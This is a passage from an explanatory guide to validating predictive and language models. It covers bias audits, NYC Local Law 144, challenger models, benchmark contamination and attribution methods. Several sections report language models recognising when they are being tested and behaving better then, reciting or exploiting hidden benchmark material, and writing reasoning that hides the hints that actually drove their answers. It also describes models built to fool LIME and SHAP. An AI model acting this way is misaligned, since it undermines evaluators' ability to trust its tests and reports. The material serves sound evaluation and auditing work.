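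Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. They changed only the names and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to be significant. Being listed first improved a person's ranking by 0.11 of a place, at least as much as any group difference they measured. The test was less sensitive for loans, where it could have missed a ranking penalty of up to 0.13 of a place.

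These findings don't necessarily contradict one another, because the researchers used different models and asked for different things. A model might invite more women to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them. Realistic detail in the task may also affect the results. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that adding such detail to a hiring task produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. The validator should therefore test the exact version of the model that the deployer will use, give it the same instructions and ask for the same kind of answer.

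She should also check that the test can detect a bias if there is one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of their rankings. They measured a disparity of half a place as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect one of a tenth of a place. They also found that when asked what a plain paired comparison was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Models that recognise a test may behave better during it than in real use, so the researchers based their ranking results on groups of applicants who also differed in quality, which made the purpose less obvious.

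An average gap can also mislead in both directions. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), one of nine changes to applicants' details had a statistically significant effect on scores, but the shift was only 0.007, well inside the tolerance of 0.02. But an average gap of zero can hide many changed decisions. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes a search system that ranked 50 invented candidates who all had the same name. When the researchers gave all 50 the same new name, so nobody gained an advantage, the top candidate still changed in 45.5% of trials. A validator should measure the average gap and also count how many decisions change.

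Names are a crude marker of a person's group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes that they also suggest social class and that some signal race more clearly than others. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different signs of the same group have different average effects on a model's answers, so a test that uses only names may miss a reaction to other signs, such as membership of a Black engineers' society.

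A paired test also can't replace a comparison of errors between groups. The care-management model didn't use race, so changing a patient's race would have left the score the same, and the model would have passed.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, which is at the four-fifths threshold. The law doesn't require any particular result, but other anti-discrimination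 laws still apply.

The impact ratio is convenient because an employer can calculate it without knowing who would have done the job well. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that, for the same reason, equal ratios don't show that a tool judges qualifications accurately.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top ten would interview no women.

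Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Publishing a bad result could also invite a lawsuit, which gives employers a reason to withhold it.

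Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Many of the better results were weak evidence that a tool was unbiased. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if they set different cut-offs. When real data are scarce, an auditor may use invented data, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on sex or race, so an audit of them is likely to find little bias whatever the tool does.

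Missing information was a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women had also assessed 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all 20 were women, it would have selected between 40 and 60 of 120 women. The impact ratio could then be anything from 0.67 to 1.0. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the audits' ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

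The employer also hires the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The city has done little to offset these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller audited the enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department accepted most of the recommendations. It may also become stricter, since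 WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement in general under its new commissioner, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

### What a clean audit leaves open

A biased model can pass even a careful audit with complete data if the recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group. If the records misclassify immigrants who had only changed banks, a model that flags them is scored as correct, so its error rates for immigrants look better than they are. The validator should therefore compare how often the records are wrong in each group when she checks a sample of files.

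The audit also covers only the groups that somebody thought to test. New York's law leaves out age and disability, so an employer could publish excellent impact ratios for a tool that rejects nearly everyone over fifty. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to most large US companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against older workers as well as Black applicants and women.

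Finally, people decide what to do with the output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. In the care programme, doctors saw the scores of patients above the 55th percentile, along with other information, and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%, so the doctors corrected only a little of the model's bias. In other places, staff may make the bias worse. The lender's validator could check for this by comparing how often loan officers overrule flags for salaried and self-employed applicants.

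## Comparing the model with other models and with public benchmarks

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's answers with recorded outcomes. A validator can also compare the model with other models. People use the word "benchmarking" for two different ways of doing this. In banking it usually means building a second model for the same job and comparing the two. The Federal Reserve suggests this for models whose theory is hard to evaluate directly. Developers of language models use the word for scoring a general-purpose model on a published set of questions, so that anyone can compare its score with other models' scores.

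### Building a challenger model

Validators call the second model a challenger. It is often simpler than the model under review, and the validator trains and tests it on the same data, so that any difference in results comes from the models themselves. Suppose the lender's validator builds a logistic regression that gets 14% of the 1,500 test loans wrong, against 13% for the lender's model. That already tells her something, because the complicated model saves only 15 mistakes and a readable formula would do nearly as well. She learns more by comparing the two loan by loan:

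| | Challenger right | Challenger wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model right | 1,215 | 90 | 1,305 |
| Lender's model wrong | 75 | 120 | 195 |
| Total | 1,290 | 210 | 1,500 |

The models disagree about 165 borrowers. Only two answers are possible, so one model must be wrong each time, and the lender's is wrong in 75 cases (45%). Where the models agree, the lender's model is wrong only 9% of the time. Disagreements are therefore a good place to look for faults, and she can also list the disagreements about new applicants, long before anyone knows who will default.

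She then looks for what the 165 borrowers have in common. If 23 of them are self-employed, the models disagree about 31% of the self-employed borrowers in the test set but only 10% of the salaried ones. Reading a few of those files might reveal the uneven-income rule.

Models with similar overall scores can still disagree a great deal about individual cases. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes how Lemeshow and colleagues ran two models of the risk of dying in intensive care on 11,320 patients. The models ranked patients about equally well and were about equally well calibrated, yet they often gave the same patient very different risks.

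*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) offers two ways to measure this. Both start from a set of models about as good as the one under review and a change in predicted risk large enough to matter, such as 10 percentage points. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predicted risk would change by at least that much if the deployer switched to any one of the other models. Ambiguity is the share whose predicted risk would change by at least that much under at least one of them. Suppose the lender has 100 borrowers and two alternative models, and the first would change the predicted risk of five borrowers by that much and the second that of seven others. Discrepancy is then 7% and ambiguity 12%. The predicted risk of those 12 people depends on which of three similarly good models the lender picked, which is a good reason to have a loan officer read their applications.

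### Why agreement proves little

Both of the lender's models are wrong about 120 borrowers. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.13 × 0.14 × 1,500, or about 27. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that explains the difference. If two models are wrong in shares p₁ and p₂ of cases, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both get wrong is

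p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

For the lender's two models, ρ is about 0.53. In an example from the paper, one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. Both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% if the weaker model repeats every mistake the better one makes. A validator can't tell from the error rates alone how often both models are wrong.

Some shared errors are unavoidable, but others come from what the models have in common. Both were trained on the lender's faulty default records, so both will flag people who switch banks, and both will appear correct in the table. To find that fault, the validator has to change something the models share. She could train the challenger on a credit bureau's default records instead, then check whether the two models disagree about people who switch banks.

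She should also read some of the 120 files, since two models that contradict the record may be right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions in a public test on which all 37 language models in the study were marked wrong, and found that models had sometimes agreed with one another because the test was flawed.

Language models often make the same errors, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so agreement between better models may not be stronger evidence that an answer is right.

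Taking a vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't pick out the correct answer when too few models chose it.

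Checking a model with one from a different family doesn't help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

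A validator can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models both do this, they share an error. But this test can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that answer correctly.

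Disagreement between models is still useful. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the first wrong translation to get past its checks came to light because a second model, on trial as a way to save money, disagreed about it. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) recommends sending disagreements to human reviewers, and warns that agreement isn't enough to close a case. The same caution applies to using one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The validator should grade a sample by hand to see how far off the judge is.

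### Public tests that models have already seen

A lender can't train its own challenger to a large language model, so it will probably start with public benchmark scores. A benchmark consists of questions, reference answers and a scoring rule. Most benchmarks are on the web, and developers train language models on much of the web, so a model's training data may include the questions and answers. This is called benchmark contamination, a form of data leakage.

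*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found that some base models recited test questions. Base models are language models trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples and one test question, and stop it once it has answered. The researchers let four base models keep writing. A base model will then produce more questions in the same format, usually invented ones. Some of the four instead wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in their input.

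The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all the options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. It solved the problem, then wrote the next four in order with their official solutions. It also copied a typing error, "examble". On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, 14 of the next 15 questions it produced were exact copies.

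They repeated this on 20 benchmarks, then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

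ERNIE dropped from first place to last. Its score on HumanEval alone fell from 100% to 3.7%.

The last column is a penalty rather than an estimate of ability, because a model that can recite a problem might also have been able to solve it. It also depends on the matching rule. When the researchers counted an item as leaked even if the model reproduced only the question, ERNIE's average fell to 60.9, though it came last under both rules. Some of the smaller losses are spurious. The WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word, so a model shown one can write the other without having trained on it. Those matches account for about a third of what the DeepSeek and Hy3 models lost. But it is hard to see how ERNIE could have recited more than a thousand school maths problems with their answers unless it had trained on them.

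Finished products can show traces too. In the study, researchers gave an agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro, tasks from a benchmark whose grading rules are hidden from the models. According to an automatic judge, it stated rules that weren't in its instructions in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so in one. In another test, the researchers had it list its instructions for a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. It gave the exact range of notes that the hidden test allows for each of the four voices.

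### Tuning towards a test without seeing it

A developer can also raise a score without training on the test items. It can write similar exercises, train the model on the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. Some researchers call this "benchmaxxing". Changing the tasks may expose it, but asking the model to continue the text of a test item won't, because the model wasn't trained on those items.

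The same study compared models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on versions in which other researchers had slightly changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the changed tasks, a fall of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. This doesn't prove that the developers tuned their models to the test, because the changed tasks may be a little harder, and a model that had memorised the originals would also do worse on the changed ones. But a lender that expected 84% on its own slightly different tasks would be disappointed.

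### How much exposure raises a score

Finding a test item in a model's training data doesn't show how much it helped the model. To measure that, researchers have to expose models to test items on purpose. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out which was correct. For example, a task might ask for a program that keeps all orders above a certain value and offer four values, with the right one recorded only in a private list. Singh then trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task.

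The copies that hadn't seen an answer were right about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Copies that had seen it were right 28% to 36% of the time, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he restructured them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, got a very different result when they reworded test problems. They trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition maths problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference to how many problems the models solved, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero.

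The two results are consistent if the small models had memorised strings of text, while Singh's had learned a fact that was just as useful in the reworded task. Singh's models were also at least 20 times larger. For a validator, a sharp fall in score on altered items is therefore a warning, but a steady score doesn't rule out a problem.

### What detection can miss

A model may have seen the test even if it recites none of it, as the benchleaking researchers acknowledge. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions. In the researchers' results, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the exact reference solution, so the strict rule, which requires both, finds almost no leakage. The method may also fail on a finished assistant trained to stop after answering. A model could also have learned from a translation of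 the test or a blog post about it, which would leave no exact copy to find.

Different methods of detecting contamination can give very different results. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from a popular test of general knowledge and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. They then hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six older models to fill it in, which flagged 72.5%. Neither figure is a contamination rate, because a question can be on the web without being in the training data, and a fluent model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. A validator who reads that a benchmark is "14% contaminated" should ask how that figure was measured.

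### Tests that don't measure what their names say

A model that has never seen a test can still get a misleading score on it if the test has poor construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured the right thing, and only 16.0% used error margins or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

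Small design choices can change what a score means. Bean and colleagues point out that a maths exam for students without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle harder arithmetic. A fifth of the benchmarks also required a particular output format, so a model that reasons well may still lose marks for getting the format wrong.

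*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a "financial reasoning" benchmark ranks ten models in the same order as a general knowledge quiz, a lender learns nothing from it about financial reasoning.

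### Publishing the best of many runs

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck in the same way as one that picks the best of 20 models on a test set. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranked models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers, let some companies test versions privately and withhold the results. Meta tested 27 versions privately on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

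Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competed on the site. They submitted two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and the gap between them was due to chance. With margins that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. In practice, versions also differ in quality, so it is partly sensible to choose the best one. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

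Companies with more versions on the site also collected more of its users' questions, which they could train on. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A validator who sees an impressive public score should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried and whether the developer trained on data from the same source.

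### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can detect when they are being tested, as when they identified plain comparisons of names as bias tests. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models often detect such cues, and that some behave better when they do. This matters little for sums, which are either right or wrong, but much more for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions when breaking them would be quicker.

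The validator can make a test harder for the model to detect by building it from real requests, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. She can also compare how the model behaves in the test with how it behaves on similar requests in a trial run. If the model writes out its reasoning, she can search it for references to being tested, although a model may detect a test without this appearing in its written reasoning.

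### Testing a general-purpose model for one job

Suppose the lender wants a language model to read customers' emails and forward those from people in financial trouble to a specialist team. Public benchmark scores can help the lender choose two or three candidates, but the validator then needs her own test.

She begins with private test items, drawing 400 of the lender's past emails at random and having two experienced members of staff decide where each should have gone. That is enough to compare ordinary accuracy, but not to find rare failures. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object that private tests make it harder for outsiders to verify results, and that constantly refreshed tests make it harder to compare scores over time. These problems are serious for a public ranking but less so for one lender, which can show its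 emails to an auditor and keep some of them unchanged from year to year. The emails pass through the vendor's computers during the test, so the contract should forbid the vendor to keep them or train on them.

Next she alters known items, including any public ones that resemble the job. Some changes, such as a new name or a rewording, should leave the answer the same, while changes in meaning may call for a different answer. For example, if "I have lost my job" becomes "I have changed my job", the email should no longer go to the specialists. She can have staff answer a sample of the original and altered items to check that the altered ones aren't harder.

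She runs all of these tests on the full system that the lender will use. A public score comes from running the model with the tester's instructions and settings, but the lender will add its own instructions, let the model look up accounts and have other software act on its replies. If that software expects a one-letter code and the model writes a sentence, the software can't route the email, even if the model classified it correctly.

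Finally, she calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between candidates. Suppose model A handles 340 of the 400 emails correctly (85%) and model B 328 (82%). Because both were tested on the same emails, the difference depends only on the emails that exactly one model handled correctly. If A alone was right on 40 and B alone on 28, the difference is 12 emails, or 3 points, and its standard error is √(68 − 12²/400)/400, or 2.1 points. The interval runs from B being 1 point better to A being 7 points better. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,600 emails. If the lender doesn't want to label that many, it could reasonably choose the cheaper model.

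## Explaining individual predictions

When the lender's model flags a borrower but the challenger model doesn't, the validator will want to know why the lender's model did. If that model is too complicated to read, the validator can use an attribution method, which assigns each input a share of a single prediction.

### Shapley values

SHAP, one of the most common attribution methods, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 60% risk of default based on two inputs, her uneven income and her existing debts. The model predicts 10%, the average for all borrowers, when neither input is known. It predicts 30% when only her income is known and 20% when only her debts are known.

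The income therefore adds 20 points if the model learns it first (from 10% to 30%) but 40 points if the model already knows her debts (from 20% to 60%). A Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 | 30 |
| Debts first | 40 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to 50 points, exactly the rise from 10% to 60%. For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

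φⱼ = Σ [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)],

where J runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, |J| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(J) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so software often works from a sample of them.

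When given only the applicant's debts, the model predicts a risk of 20%, not the 30% that income's 30-point contribution might suggest. Together, the two inputs raise the risk by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits those extra points equally between them.

### What replaces a missing input

Most models need a value for every input, so the software has to replace an "unknown" income with something. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices, including zero, the average, and values drawn at random from the training data. Zero is often a bad choice because, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, its meaning can be arbitrary, and no borrower has a credit score of zero.

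Sensible choices of comparison group can also give opposite answers, so an attribution cannot be interpreted without knowing which group was used. Suppose the lender fills the gaps with values from applicants it has refused instead of from all borrowers. The prediction might then be 40% with neither input known, 45% with only her income, 55% with only her debts, and still 60% with both. Her income now gets 5 points and her debts 15, so the main reason has changed even though the model and the applicant are the same. The first calculation explains why she looks riskier than the average borrower, and the second explains why she looks riskier than other people the lender turned down.

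When inputs are correlated, software that draws each missing value without regard to the others may test the model on unrealistic cases, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that some of these combinations may be physically impossible. A model's predictions for impossible people are a poor guide to its predictions for real ones.

The alternative is to draw only values that fit what is known about the applicant, but this can give credit to inputs the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only income, and a low income raises the predicted risk from 10% to 30%. The lender's files also record tax paid, which follows exactly from income. Because the tax figure reveals the income, the two inputs split the 20-point rise equally. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the same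 example in algebra. A validator who wants to know which inputs the model uses should choose independent draws, which give the tax figure no credit. Draws that fit the known values suit questions about what information reaches the model, such as whether postcodes are standing in for ethnicity.

### LIME and saliency maps

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a weighted sum of the input features to the outputs. The weights are the explanation, and they apply only to cases close to the original.

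A saliency map does a similar job for images by colouring the pixels that matter most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Another kind, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so its result also depends on the starting image chosen.

### How attribution methods have done in tests

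Most of the well-known tests of explanation methods date from before 2025. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's prediction. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that explains how it recognises a bird should change completely. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

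The test's result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the answer, and guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map can still highlight the wrong place. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists.

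A dishonest developer can also rig the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated by race on real data while both methods gave innocent explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificially altered cases, so a model can hide its discrimination by behaving well on those cases. Researchers were still proposing defences six years later, in *SHLIME* (2025). A bias audit is a simpler safeguard because it compares results for real applicants, and would reveal the discrimination whatever the explanations showed.

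Explanations produced in good faith also often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six explanation methods to the same predictions. The median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means they rank features in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept the method fixed and changed the model, and found that models with matching predictions can get different SHAP attributions. A validator who retrains the lender's model may therefore get the same decisions but different explanations for them.

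### Why an attribution guarantees so little

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; formally published in 2024) proves that part of the problem is unavoidable. Its theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that are both "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the comparison prediction. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets credit for its own. For any model class about as flexible as a neural network, these methods can't guarantee a better-than-chance answer to whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input matters at all.

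A SHAP value may not show how a small change in an input would affect the prediction. If a model uses only income to predict an applicant's risk, the SHAP value of her income is her predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. When both are 10%, the SHAP value is zero, yet the model might predict 40% if she earned £10 a month less. This can happen because the SHAP value compares her with people whose incomes may be very different from hers.

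The theorem covers only the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against what the networks did when an input changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

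Later work has confirmed the result and suggested a partial fix. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. It proves that a SHAP explanation of a decision tree rules out nothing if the tree can be arbitrarily deep, but is informative if the tree is known to be shallow. An attribution is therefore more informative when the developer can also show that the model is simple or changes smoothly. Developers are least likely to be able to show this for the models that most need explaining.

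### Attributions as leads

Attributions are still useful to someone who intends to test them. Günther and colleagues accept that their results may not be a big problem for people exploring data or debugging code, and much of a validator's work is debugging. If the number of calls from the debt collection team gets the most credit in nearly every loan the model flags, the validator has probably found a leaked input, which she can confirm by checking the dates. A saliency map that highlights the hospital's marker on every X-ray would be an equally good clue that the model is using a shortcut.

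Following a false lead wastes an hour or so. Treating a low attribution as proof that a feature doesn't matter is more dangerous. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trials' measured results. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow. Likewise, the lender's validator can't conclude from a low attribution for postcodes that the model doesn't use them.

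### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models after the fact, because the explanations can be, in words Günther and colleagues quote, "misleading and often wrong". She argued that high-stakes decisions call for a model people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few weights. The model is then its own explanation, so nobody has to wonder whether the two match.

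The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model varies a lot. In the pneumonia project, neural networks ranked patients much better than logistic regression did, but the lender's readable challenger does nearly as well as its model. Published comparisons may exaggerate the loss if leakage inflates the scores of complex models more, as it did in the civil-war papers, so a deployer should measure the loss on its own data. For photographs and free text, often no readable model works well enough to compare.

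Reading also takes effort and knowledge. The asthma rule was in plain words, but somebody still had to notice it.

### Validation where explanation is impractical

Regulators could instead put more weight on whether a model works. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that validation is often cheaper and more practical than explanation, and that poor explanations can make people trust a model even when its recommendations are wrong. They want regulators to require testing before and after deployment and to set up independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems. They want both validation and explanation where the cost is reasonable, and would rely mainly on validation where explanation isn't feasible. They also warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity.

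An opaque model with good test results is safer than a readable one nobody has tested. But tests on past cases can miss some faults. One pneumonia model, for example, rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death, because past patients with asthma had received more intensive care. A refused applicant also can't learn from good test results what she could change.

### When a language model explains itself

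Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers another kind of explanation. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. The usual test is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check the reasoning for any acknowledgment of the hint's influence.

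Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason at length admit the professor's influence far more often than ordinary ones. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 models with downloadable weights, and also gives the results of an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025):

| Test | Model | Admitted the hint |
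|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, six kinds of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025, professor's opinion | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary model) | 7% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young, 2026, five kinds of hint | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 40% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 75% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 90% |

The three reported rates at which DeepSeek-R1 admitted using a hint range from 39% to 75%. Young thinks the difference from Chen's figure probably comes from more explicit hints, a looser definition of admitting and possible updates to the model. Even on identical answers, Young's average across the 12 models was 70% with one automatic judge and 83% with another method. Models admitted using an answer key described as stolen 79% of the time, but admitted following what the prompt said was their own earlier answer only 36% of the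 time. In Chua and Evans's tests, models that changed their answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" almost never gave the question as the reason.

The validator also needs to see the model's reasoning as well as the reply a customer gets. In a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers.

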